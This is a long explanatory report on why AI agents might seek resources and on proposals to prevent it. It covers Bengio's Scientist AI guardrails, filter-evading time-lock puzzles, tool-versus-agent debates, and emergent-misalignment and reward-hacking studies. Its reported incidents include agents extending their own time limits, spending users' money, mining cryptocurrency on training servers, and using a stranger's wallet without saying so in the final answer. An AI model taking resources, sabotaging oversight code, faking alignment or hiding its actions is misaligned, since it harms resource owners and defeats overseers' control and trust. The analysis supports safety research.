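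The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users. To let this happen, the guardrail would have to misjudge about 100 critical replies to each user. If 1 per cent of predictors made each of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The case for a small C is that nothing in training rewards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for example if they shared a feature that training strengthens.

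The theorem assumes that C is finite and that training never reaches a type of predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start. Safety also requires the ideal posterior to be safe behind the guardrail, and checking answers one by one doesn't establish that. Suppose 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1. Each would pass a threshold of 0.5, but if the increases added up, they would raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 2 per cent.

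### How the rarity argument could fail

The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ depends on the assumption that the errors are independent, which the paper presents only as an illustration. A neural network uses the same weights to answer many questions, so one fault can affect many answers. If one predictor in 100 underestimated every kind of psychological harm, it could make all 10,000 errors at once, and the share of dangerous predictors would be closer to 1 in 100.

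Bengio and colleagues point out that broad errors tend to move a predictor into a different band because they change its error score. But R is the share of dangerous predictors in the worst of all the bands, including those with poor scores. In an appendix, they give a refined bound that weights each band by the chance that training is in it, which helps once training has left the worst bands. They also acknowledge there that dangerous predictors could be common if the relevant errors hardly affect the score.

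The guardrail's rule also allows a simpler failure that requires no coordination. A predictor that gave every action the same probability of harm would never show an increase, so the guardrail would withhold nothing. This might do little damage if the predictor's other answers were equally uninformative, but it could do a lot if the guardrail was checking another agent's plans.

Nobody can yet calculate C or R for a real system. Almost no random network predicts well, so it is very hard to sample the low-error bands before training. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not prove the claim. The paper also gives a weaker result that does not depend on the rarity argument. With enough computing, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior and becomes as safe as it, but this does not show that the predictor is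 safe earlier in training.

The argument also covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones. One of the paper's examples is a single actor accumulating economic, computational or political resources beyond a specified threshold. Taking over a data centre by deceiving its owners for months would fit that description. Using a colleague's account to order 500 tests might require only one wrong answer about one plan, so the rarity argument barely applies to it.

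### One search for an antibiotic

Suppose a laboratory uses this system to look for an antibiotic, with a budget of 200 tests. The scaffold, whose code engineers can inspect, chooses experiments and books a robot; the predictor can do neither. The scaffold draws up candidate experiments, perhaps with suggestions from staff or a language model. The explainer proposes hypotheses, such as that a compound breaks down the bacterium's cell wall. The predictor then estimates how likely each hypothesis is and what each experiment would show.

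The scaffold might use these estimates and the formula of Orseau and colleagues to calculate which experiment would yield the most information. If the guardrail allows that experiment, the scaffold requests laboratory time. The measurement comes back marked as an observation, and the scaffold includes it in its next question. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes systems that run a similar loop of hypotheses and experiments in automated laboratories. In Bengio's design, the trained predictor has no control over the loop.

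The scaffold around a predictor can reintroduce an incentive to acquire resources. In the earlier 52-week example, taking machines unnoticed led to more discoveries than asking for them or doing without. An honest predictor's forecasts would reflect this. A scaffold that chose the plan with the most expected discoveries would therefore take the machines, even though training gave the predictor no incentive to acquire them. Engineers can read the scaffold's rule and add a requirement for approval, which is an advantage over a goal hidden in a network. But even if the code is easy to read, engineers may struggle to foresee which of 10,000 plans it will pick.

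The guardrail would stop the plan if the developers had listed unauthorised use of equipment as a harm, but would probably let it through if they had listed only injuries and escaped bacteria.

The scaffold may also call an untrusted agent that learned to seek resources during its own training. Less obviously, resource-seeking could arise in a learned component that chooses which tools to use. Bengio and colleagues say that such a component's success should be measured by how much it reduces the predictor's error score, not by what it achieves in the world. More computing usually reduces that error, so if the component could rent processors, it might learn to seek them to improve the predictions. Running it on a fixed amount of computing would prevent this.

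### Limits the proposal accepts

The paper gives requirements for marking sources but no finished algorithm. This is a serious gap, because the software would have to process a vast amount of text and classify a table in a journal, for example, as either a measurement or an author's claim about one. If it marked false claims as observations, the predictor would learn from them as facts.

The safety argument doesn't cover misuse either. A person could ask an honest predictor which of several changes would make a bacterium more dangerous. The guardrail might block the question, but someone who had obtained the predictor could run it without the guardrail. The argument also leaves out adversarial questions and groups of predictors that interact.

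People could still build the predictor into an agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described how a program could repeatedly query the predictor for what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out the answer and feed back the result. The program could also store the memory that the predictor lacks. The 2026 paper argues that developers could in principle recover ordinary next-word prediction from the predictor's answers. Somebody could then use it to write text as a chatbot does, including requests for machines. Marking the sources was meant to prevent the predictor from imitating such requests.

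In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) present Scientist AI as one of several layers of protection. In their example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates whether it will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Separate software limits the agent's permissions and network connections, and people set the risk thresholds. A laboratory would therefore still need its own access controls, whatever the predictor estimates.

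### Requests that a filter cannot recognise

A guardrail has to distinguish harmful requests and plans from harmless ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no efficient filter can do this. Their main proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, messages that are quick to seal but take a long calculation to open. In one type, the solver has to square a number repeatedly, and extra processors don't help because each step needs the result of the one before.

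Suppose an attacker takes an instruction to use another group's account, seals it in a time-lock puzzle, and hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking request. A large model has time to open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter doesn't, and it can't tell the request from an innocent one. To block such requests, the filter would have to refuse innocent ones too. A second theorem, about outputs, shows that for any model there is another of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can tell those outputs from the first model's. This holds even for filters that run for longer than the model. Both results rely on the widely used but unproven assumption that time-lock puzzles exist.

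Ball and colleagues apply these results to Scientist AI. The 2025 proposal already required a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, which avoids the first theorem. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone who had such a guardrail would use the untrusted agent at all. One answer is that checking a plan is often easier than finding one, so a predictor might still be useful for checking an agent's proposals, but this doesn't help if the agent has hidden the harm in them.

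They also acknowledge that the models in their proofs are contrived. The theorems show that such models can exist, not that ordinary training produces them. They defend studying contrived cases by citing a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had looked artificial until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The results rule out a general guarantee from filtering, but a filter could still catch most careless or unsophisticated attempts. The 2026 safety bound doesn't contradict these results, since it excludes adversarial requests and honest mistakes caused by too little computing.

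### Forecasts that make themselves true

If training rewarded the accuracy of forecasts after their release, the predictor could learn to make performative forecasts that come true because people read them, like the earlier example of a forecast that causes a bank run.

An earlier remedy is Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose a device hides one answer in every hundred, chosen at random. The developers later compare the hidden answer with what happened and reward the oracle for accuracy. People can read the other 99 answers, but those earn no reward. A forecast of a bank run can't raise its own score by causing the run, because only unread forecasts are scored. For the same reason, the oracle gains nothing by persuading a reader to buy it more processors.

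The oracle learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, so its prediction may be wrong once people do. It can estimate how likely a bank is to fail if no warning is published, but the regulator may want to know what will happen after one is. Rewards also come slowly when the question is about next year. Bengio and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 2025, in which the system makes predictions about a simulated world where it does not exist or has no effect.

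The 2026 design instead asks the predictor what would follow from publishing each possible forecast. A forecast q of an event y, given information x, is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(forecast = q))

The term do(forecast = q) means that the scaffold sets the forecast to q, whatever else is true. Suppose the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing after any forecast below one half, and a 90 per cent chance after any higher forecast. Forecasts of 5 and 90 per cent are then both consistent. The scaffold chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast with less expected harm. If no forecast is consistent, it can choose the one with the smallest mismatch or publish nothing.

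This keeps the choice between consistent answers out of the predictor's training, but somebody still has to make it. Publishing the 5 per cent forecast helps to save the bank. For a forecast about research, one consistent answer might lead a funder to buy new laboratories, and another might lead it to close a project. A scaffold that selected the answer with more expected discoveries would use the predictor's honest forecasts to obtain equipment.

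### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, does not appear to have published results from a working prototype. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the formal argument a mathematical framework, and the paper itself reports no experiments. The organisation started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

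In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components of the system at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the Canadian and German governments have since committed C$300 million, partly for more researchers and computing power.

The long-term plan is to train the predictor from scratch, because an existing language model would bring habits it learned from imitating people. But Bengio and colleagues suggest first trying an easier experiment, fine-tuning an existing model on marked sources with the new objective to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. A laboratory could also give the original and fine-tuned models the earlier test with an unguarded second account and compare the results.

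## Narrower training: single fields and divided work

Bengio's predictor would learn about every subject, including people, and its safety would depend on how developers trained it. Another approach is to make a research system narrower. Developers can train it on fewer subjects, allow it fewer kinds of action, or give it smaller tasks, and they can do any of these without the others. For example, a model trained only on chemistry may still be able to order reagents. A chatbot trained on most of the internet may only be able to output text. A general agent with live software tools may be given only a small task, such as checking one calculation.

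These restrictions make resource-seeking less likely in different ways. A system that can take few kinds of action has few ways to obtain machines, however useful they would be. On a small task, extra machines have little time to make up for the effort of getting them. Training on fewer subjects may keep a system from learning how people obtain equipment, or from learning their habit of asking for it.

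### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, is narrow in subject, action and task. It predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, using related sequences from other organisms as clues. It outputs a position for each atom and a confidence score for each amino acid. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how training compared its predictions with structures found by experiment, of which about 170,000 had been published. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose structures were not yet public, its typical error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

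More resources would have improved AlphaFold's score. It could have learned from more protein structures, and it benefits from extra computing on each protein because it refines a draft by passing it through the network again. But the programmers set the number of passes, and the network has no output that can request another. No prediction it made in training ever gave it more computing power or more structures to learn from, so training had no resource-acquiring behaviour to strengthen.

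AlphaFold's training included some feedback. DeepMind had an earlier version predict structures for about 350,000 more proteins, then trained the final version partly on those predictions. The earlier version's predictions therefore affected the final version's training data, but they could not affect how many machines either version had.

AlphaFold advanced science because people decided which proteins to study and how to use its predictions. If a laboratory connected it to an agent that chooses and orders experiments, that agent could have a reason to seek more equipment, and AlphaFold would be one of its tools. The approach is hard to copy in other fields because few have so much data with such a clear measure of error. AlphaFold was trained on a public archive of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades building.

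### Science without people

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes "STEM AI", a much more capable system that would still be narrow in subject. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't modelling anything else. The main aim is to keep it from learning how people behave, because a system without a detailed model of human behaviour would be much worse at deceiving anyone. Hubinger also suggests that modelling agents such as humans makes a system more likely to become an agent itself.

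Training a system only on STEM subjects makes resource-seeking less likely in two ways. The system would have less opportunity to pick up goals by imitating people, and it would struggle to persuade an administrator to raise its quota. But extra machines would be just as useful to it. Hubinger expects that the best possible STEM systems would still have instrumental goals that put them at odds with people, so the proposal works only if training stops short of producing such a system.

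While solving a problem, the system might build a second model that does consider the outside world, which could re-form the links. Hubinger's possible remedies are to prevent the network from learning to search for the best option at all, or to ensure that any such search looks no further than the present step. The list of subjects leaves another gap because it includes engineering, which covers computer networks. A system that understood networks could find an unprotected server without knowing anything about its owner.

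The restriction also limits the system's uses. Hubinger thinks that work on protein folding or nanotechnology could bring enough benefit to justify it. But an antibiotic has to work in patients, and it is hard to study patients without learning about people. The system also could not help align other AI systems with human wishes. Hubinger worries that it might therefore speed up the development of technology needed to build dangerous AI without making that AI any safer.

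### Dividing the work among services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) takes the opposite approach, limiting a system's task but not its knowledge. A good translation system may need to know about chemistry, sport and human motives, but it only translates text. Drexler proposes dividing research into similarly limited tasks for many AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. This includes reinforcement-learning agents that work in episodes, so the antibiotic agent with its 200 tests would count as a service.

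Nate Soares has warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. Drexler replies that cancer research consists of many tasks. Separate systems could model cells, run experiments, compare proposals and allocate funds, while people supervised the work that affects patients or involves large sums, as laws and institutions already require. He sees no clear technical advantage in giving the whole job to one general agent.

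Drexler's main argument is that acquiring resources improves the score only for some goals. Bostrom's thesis applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration, whereas a service that has to finish by tonight would waste effort by building a power station. Drexler adds that developers who optimise services for efficiency will tend to remove planning that is irrelevant to the task.

By the formula from the 52-week example, a service with eight hours to screen compounds gains nothing from machines that take ten weeks to obtain. But if it can double its rate by opening another group's account in ten minutes, it gains from doing so on any task longer than 20 minutes. A time limit, like a heavy discount on later results, removes the incentive for slow acquisition but not for quick theft. To remove the incentive for theft, the developer has to give the service enough machines to finish comfortably,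 or the other group has to lock its account.

The incentive to acquire resources could return in the component that coordinates the services. Suppose each call to a screening service is limited to ten hours of machine time. A coordinator scored on discoveries per year could call the service a thousand times, using 10,000 hours, and could raise its score further by obtaining more machines. It would still have the original broad objective, even though each service was bounded. Drexler says that coordinating tasks, such as supplying resources and choosing between projects, are bounded too. That is true of a coordinator that has to divide a budget by the end of the month, provided somebody has fixed the size of the budget. He also warns that linked services could begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

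Drexler proposes managing untrustworthy components by having many different systems check one another. He argues that collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows and as their histories, knowledge and objectives diverge. Suppose five reviewing services each have a 40 per cent chance of missing a plan that uses stolen machine time. All five will miss it about 1 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 40 per cent of the time if they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes.

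The second case has become more realistic since Drexler wrote. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written more than four years later, says he neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. He seemed to expect developers to train a separate model from scratch for each task. If a single foundation model proposes, reviews and budgets, the services are much more alike than his argument assumes, although developers can still give them different information and permissions.

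### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed limiting what a system can do while leaving its knowledge and tasks broad. He compared a safe AI to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. A *tool* in his sense calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given its data, and explains the result to a person. An *agent* makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

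A tool AI can't act on its conclusions, so it can recommend buying a thousand processors but can't buy them. Karnofsky considered the objection that a tool needs to collect data and might do so dangerously. He replied that it would treat its existing data as fixed and openly explain what further data would be useful and why. People could then let it collect some kinds of data by itself once their reviews had shown that this was safe.

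*Tools want to become agents* describes one way the link could re-form. If somebody asks a tool for the best plan within their resources, those resources include the tool, which may be better than anyone else at carrying out the plan. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI act. A person who reads that recommendation can decline it, so the danger is greatest when people have stopped reading carefully. A summary may also leave out a drawback that would have mattered to them.

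Drexler suggests reducing an adviser's incentive to mislead by scoring it on what its plan would yield if adopted, rather than on actual results. Suppose a research plan would yield ten findings if the laboratory adopted it, and the laboratory has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. An adviser scored on actual results expects five findings, or nine if exaggeration raises the chance to 90 per cent. An adviser scored on what the plan would yield if adopted expects ten either way, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. It would still prefer a plan that includes stolen machines if that plan would yield 12.

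In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gwern argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, one of which is speed. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the rest of the system can make it more than twice as fast. This reason is much weaker in a laboratory. If a supervisor takes ten minutes to approve a two-week experiment, removing the supervisor saves about 0.05 per cent of the time. In fields where a computer can check a result within seconds, removing the supervisor could save nearly all of it.

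Gwern's other reason is that agents can become more intelligent because they choose what to learn from. Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest dose that kills a bacterium, to within a thousandth of the possible range. This takes about a thousand tests if the doses are fixed in advance, but only about ten if the researcher chooses each dose after seeing the last result and halves the remaining range every time. Gwern applies the same reasoning to how a system chooses the amount of computing it uses on each problem, the examples it trains on and the experiments it runs. His best-known example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves of human players and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

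Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent can learn to recognise when acting doesn't help, and he concedes that agents are harder to build and may need much more computing power to train.

Much of his evidence, however, doesn't require the kind of agency that leads to resource-seeking. One of his examples is attention, which lets a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input. AlphaFold uses attention but has no way to acquire resources. AlphaGo played against itself inside a game that gave it no access to outside machines. Even in the dose search, a tool could recommend each dose and a technician could run the test, and they would still need only ten tests. The gain comes from using earlier results to choose experiments, which a tool can do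 if somebody keeps giving it the results.

A system that chooses its own experiments has a use for more of them, though, and developers who want faster results have a reason to let it run them. Gwern argues persuasively that developers face this pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's website, similarly argues that companies are trying to build agents because customers want them.

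### Which systems made the discoveries

*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?* concerns how the dispute has turned out. Karnofsky expected tools to be the default form of advanced AI. Commercially, gwern has been closer to the truth, because the leading companies now sell general models that act as agents. The scientific results of 2025 and 2026 are more mixed.

Specialised systems have continued to make discoveries. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) used models trained on chemical structures to design new compounds. They synthesised 24, of which seven selectively killed or inhibited bacteria. In mice, one compound reduced gonorrhoea infections and another reduced infections with a drug-resistant staphylococcus. People chose which designs to make and ran the tests, so the system contributed to a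 possible antibiotic without having any way to order the compounds itself.

In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, an exam for school students, two DeepMind systems built for mathematics scored 28 points out of 42. People had to translate the problems into a formal language for them, and the systems took up to three days on some problems. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, working in ordinary language within the students' time limit. The exam questions had known answers, so the comparison shows skill at solving problems but not at discovering new mathematics.

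Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies a general model to a narrow task. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 1969 method it improved on. It also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Google gained this large resource by deciding to use the rule, and AlphaEvolve's score didn't depend on whether it received any of the recovered capacity.

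The largest recent claim comes from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026 with 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, but OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians have had almost no time to check the collection. Even a correct Lean proof shows only that the formal statement is true, so someone still has to judge whether that statement matches the claim in the manuscript and whether the result is new.

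If most of the manuscripts are found to be correct, they will be strong evidence that an advanced language model can do original mathematics, but they won't settle the dispute between Karnofsky and gwern, because a person can check a proof without giving the model that wrote it access to anything. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 designed the experiments, but staff still bought the reagents. General models have therefore produced results while people controlled the resources. This supports Karnofsky's view on safety, even though the systems are much less specialised than Drexler expected.

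### When narrow training has broad effects

Developers who want a narrow service often fine-tune a general language model, training it further on examples of one task. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed that this can change a model's behaviour far outside the task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming.

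On eight selected questions, the model trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers, and neither did a version trained on similar code where the requests explained that it was for a security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. In another test, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so an ordinary safety check could have missed the problem.

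Other researchers soon reproduced the effect. Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice instead of code. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, linked the effect to an internal feature that is active when a model represents morally bad characters. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

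In these experiments, researchers chose the bad examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, examined a case closer to what could happen by accident. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed cheating. One way to cheat was to make a program exit with a success signal before the tests ran.

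As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of runs. When they asked about its goals, half its responses included private reasoning about pretending to be aligned. Ordinary training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

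Preventing the cheating worked, as did more varied safety training. More surprisingly, so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model went on cheating, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As with the security class, the same behaviour did less harm when the training context made it legitimate. This is only a partial solution for a laboratory, because a model that cheats on experiments is of little use even if it is honest about everything else.

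Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer evidence on why the effect spreads. They found that some questions produced much worse answers than others after narrow fine-tuning. The model's internal activity on reading a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's activity in similar directions on the training examples and on unrelated questions. They tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the broad damage.

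The results suggest that the bad behaviour spreads because of what the general model has already learned. Its training text includes criminals, liars and rebellious computers, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of bad conduct can make it behave more like them in all contexts. AlphaFold has learned nothing of this kind. If it were trained on false structures, it would presumably predict more false structures, but it could not start praising dictators or sabotaging code. The experiments are therefore evidence about narrow fine-tuning of broad models, and don't count against systems that were narrow from the start.

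These studies do count against a low-effort version of Hubinger's or Drexler's proposal. A developer could fine-tune a general model on chemistry and call the result a chemistry system, but the model would still know what passwords are for. If some of the chemistry tasks rewarded faked results, it might also become more willing to use one. The studies mostly measured harmful answers, deception and sabotage, so they don't show how often such a model would take another group's machines. To find out, a developer would have to test the system on tasks outside chemistry, with access to tools and an unguarded account.

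## Resources taken by AI agents, 2024 to 2026

In several cases from 2024 to 2026, AI agents used other people's accounts, money or processors that they could access, though these resources did not always help with the assigned task. Most of the public evidence comes from the agents' developers.

### Time limits and small bills

In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI published The AI Scientist, software that used commercial language models to propose machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. Sakana had set a time limit on the experiments. When some ran over, the system tried to edit its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until someone intervened, and in a third it saved so many copies of its work that they filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

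Nobody had approved the extra time, which would have helped to finish the assigned experiments. Sakana had not trained the models for this work, so the behaviour arose in use. The company itself reported the behaviour. Programmers often raise a time limit when a job exceeds it, so imitation of this habit explains the edit to the time limit at least as well as an interest in computing time does. The relaunching looks like an ordinary bug.

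In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, spent $31.43 of a user's money on groceries without permission. The user had asked it to compare prices, according to the AI Incident Database. Operator also skipped the confirmation that OpenAI said it required before purchases, and OpenAI acknowledged the failure. Comparing prices doesn't require buying anything, and the agent had no use for the groceries, so this looks more like a misread instruction than an attempt to acquire something.

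In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user says that a coding agent used up its subscription allowance, then wrote a program that made paid calls to a model and spent $453 in a day. The access key was in the agent's working folder because the user's application needed it. The user had expected the agent to ask before spending money, as a different company's agent always had. This is one person's unverified account. If it is accurate, the agent replaced computing it had run out of with computing that somebody else paid for, so the case fits the four links more closely than the grocery order does.

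### Mining on ROME's training servers

ROME is an open-source coding agent from Alibaba. Its developers' technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes training it on software tasks such as repairing a program. Each task ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited network traffic, and automatic tests checked the result.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the company's internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The training team concluded that an agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining. An agent had also opened a remote-access connection between a cloud machine and an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the defences against incoming traffic.

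Nobody had authorised the mining or the connection. The task prompts did not ask for either, and the team says the tasks did not require them. The evidence comes from Alibaba's own firewall and training logs, and no outside investigator appears to have published a check of it.

The team calls the acts "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase is awkward because an instrumental act helps to reach a goal, while a side effect is something the agent was not aiming at. A resource can still be useful when a task doesn't require it, as a second incubator is to a laboratory that could manage with one. The remote connection might have been useful if it gave the agent access to files or tools that its sandbox lacked. Mining is harder to explain, because coins don't repair a program and mining takes processing power away from other work. The first of the four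 links therefore seems to be missing, unless the agent planned to spend the coins, and the team reports no such plan.

### Reinforcement, imitation or an intruder

If episodes with mining earn the same average reward as episodes without it, the policy-gradient formula from earlier gives an average change of zero in the agent's tendency to mine. If mining slows the work and causes a few failures, training weakens that tendency. Reinforcement could still strengthen mining by chance. Suppose an agent makes 64 attempts at a task and mines during two of them, and those two happen to pass the tests while most of the others fail. A method that gives one reward to the whole episode strengthens everything the agent did in those two attempts, including the mining. These chance effects should cancel out over many batches, but mining could become more common for a while first.

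An indirect effect is more plausible. Agents that explore their surroundings and try every tool they find may solve more tasks, so training could strengthen exploration in general and produce some mining as a result. The attempts to reach the internal network and the term "side effect" both fit this explanation. If it were correct, though, violations would probably have become more common as training went on, but the team found that they recurred intermittently, with no clear pattern over time.

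ROME could also have learned the behaviour from text. Its training data drew on about a million software repositories and included roughly 300 billion tokens (pieces of words) of agent sessions generated by stronger models. The team also collected terminal sessions from developer forums, some of them about system administration. Public code includes mining programs, and accounts of hacked servers often describe a remote connection followed by mining. A model working on a machine full of graphics processors might repeat that pattern. Imitation doesn't require the agent to gain anything from mining, but it doesn't explain why a model would start mining during a software task unless something in the task prompted it.

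The team first suspected an intruder or a misconfigured network. It then compared the firewall's alerts with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The logs also showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. The timing is good evidence against an independent intruder, who would have had no reason to be active only during those episodes.

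The timing is weaker evidence against the possibility that the tasks contained hostile material. The team drew tasks from more than 20,000 public repositories, and building software usually involves downloading other people's packages. If one package contained a hidden mining program, the agent could have started it with an ordinary build command, and the logs would show the same timing. A file might also have contained instructions addressed to an AI agent. A hidden miner would not explain the remote connection as easily, since the team says the agent both established and used it.

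It is also unclear which model did the mining. The team refers to reinforcement learning, but it describes the incident in its explanation of how it created training data, which involved having several other models attempt tasks. If one of those models was responsible, ROME's rewards can't explain the mining.

The following records and tests would help to separate the explanations:

| Evidence | If reinforcement caused it | If the agent was imitating text | If a task contained hostile material |
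|---|---|---|---|
| Commands just before the mining | Part of wide exploration that often earned reward | Close to a published script | An ordinary build command, or instructions in a file |
| Wallet that received the coins | No clear prediction | An address from public code | An address in the task's files |
| Same tasks, using the model from before reinforcement learning | Less mining | About as much mining | Mining on the affected tasks |
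| Same tasks with suspicious files removed | Mining continues | Mining probably continues | Mining stops |

If the agent had created the wallet and saved its key, that would suggest it planned to use the money. In its account of the incident, the team doesn't identify the wallet or report how much the agent mined, how many episodes involved mining, or how many episodes there were in total. It seems unlikely that the agent was directly rewarded for mining, or that an intruder acted alone. The published evidence isn't enough to tell whether the mining arose as a by-product of exploration, from imitation or from hostile material, and more than one of these may have contributed.

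### What the ROME team changed

After the incident, the team reviewed its logs and sorted the problems into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within limits, and untrustworthy or deceptive behaviour. It then collected, bought and generated examples of each. An automated system inserted dangers into ordinary tasks through the prompt, the software repository or the descriptions of tools. It might, for instance, nudge an agent towards altering protected system files as a shortcut. The team also prepared solutions that avoided these dangers, for use in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

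This remedy is a version of the scope training described earlier. It covers both hostile material and the agent's own initiative, which is sensible when the cause is uncertain. But the team's description of it gives no count of violations before and after, so it's hard to know how well it worked. If the cause was a general habit of exploring, a few thousand examples of good conduct might not cover the next thing an agent finds. The firewall detected the mining although nobody had predicted it, which is a reason to keep network controls however the agent is trained.

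### Spending from somebody else's wallet

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI was training an internal research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family on a programming assignment to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype. The assignment included replacing placeholder addresses with working contracts on Sepolia, according to the OpenAI incident report quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*. Sepolia is a practice version of the Ethereum blockchain, and its currency has no market value. Putting a contract on it still requires a fee in that currency, and OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet.

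The model first tried to get free test currency and failed. It then wrote a program to look for wallets whose keys were effectively public, checked 362 addresses and found one with enough to pay the fee. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's written reasoning, which considered whether using the money was ethical and concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The model's final answer didn't mention that it had spent money from someone else's wallet.

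Unlike the ROME agent, this model needed the resource to finish its task, and its reasoning linked the money directly to that task. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* reports that the model moved no currency to another wallet and that the account lost only the fees. The model showed no sign of saving anything for later.

Protos reports that the model's instructions allowed it to deploy new contracts if it found no existing ones, but this permission did not cover spending a stranger's money. The model could have reported that it had no funds, as GPT-5.5 reported the budget shortfall in the office tests. Like most of the models that took shortcuts in those tests, it tried the legitimate method first.

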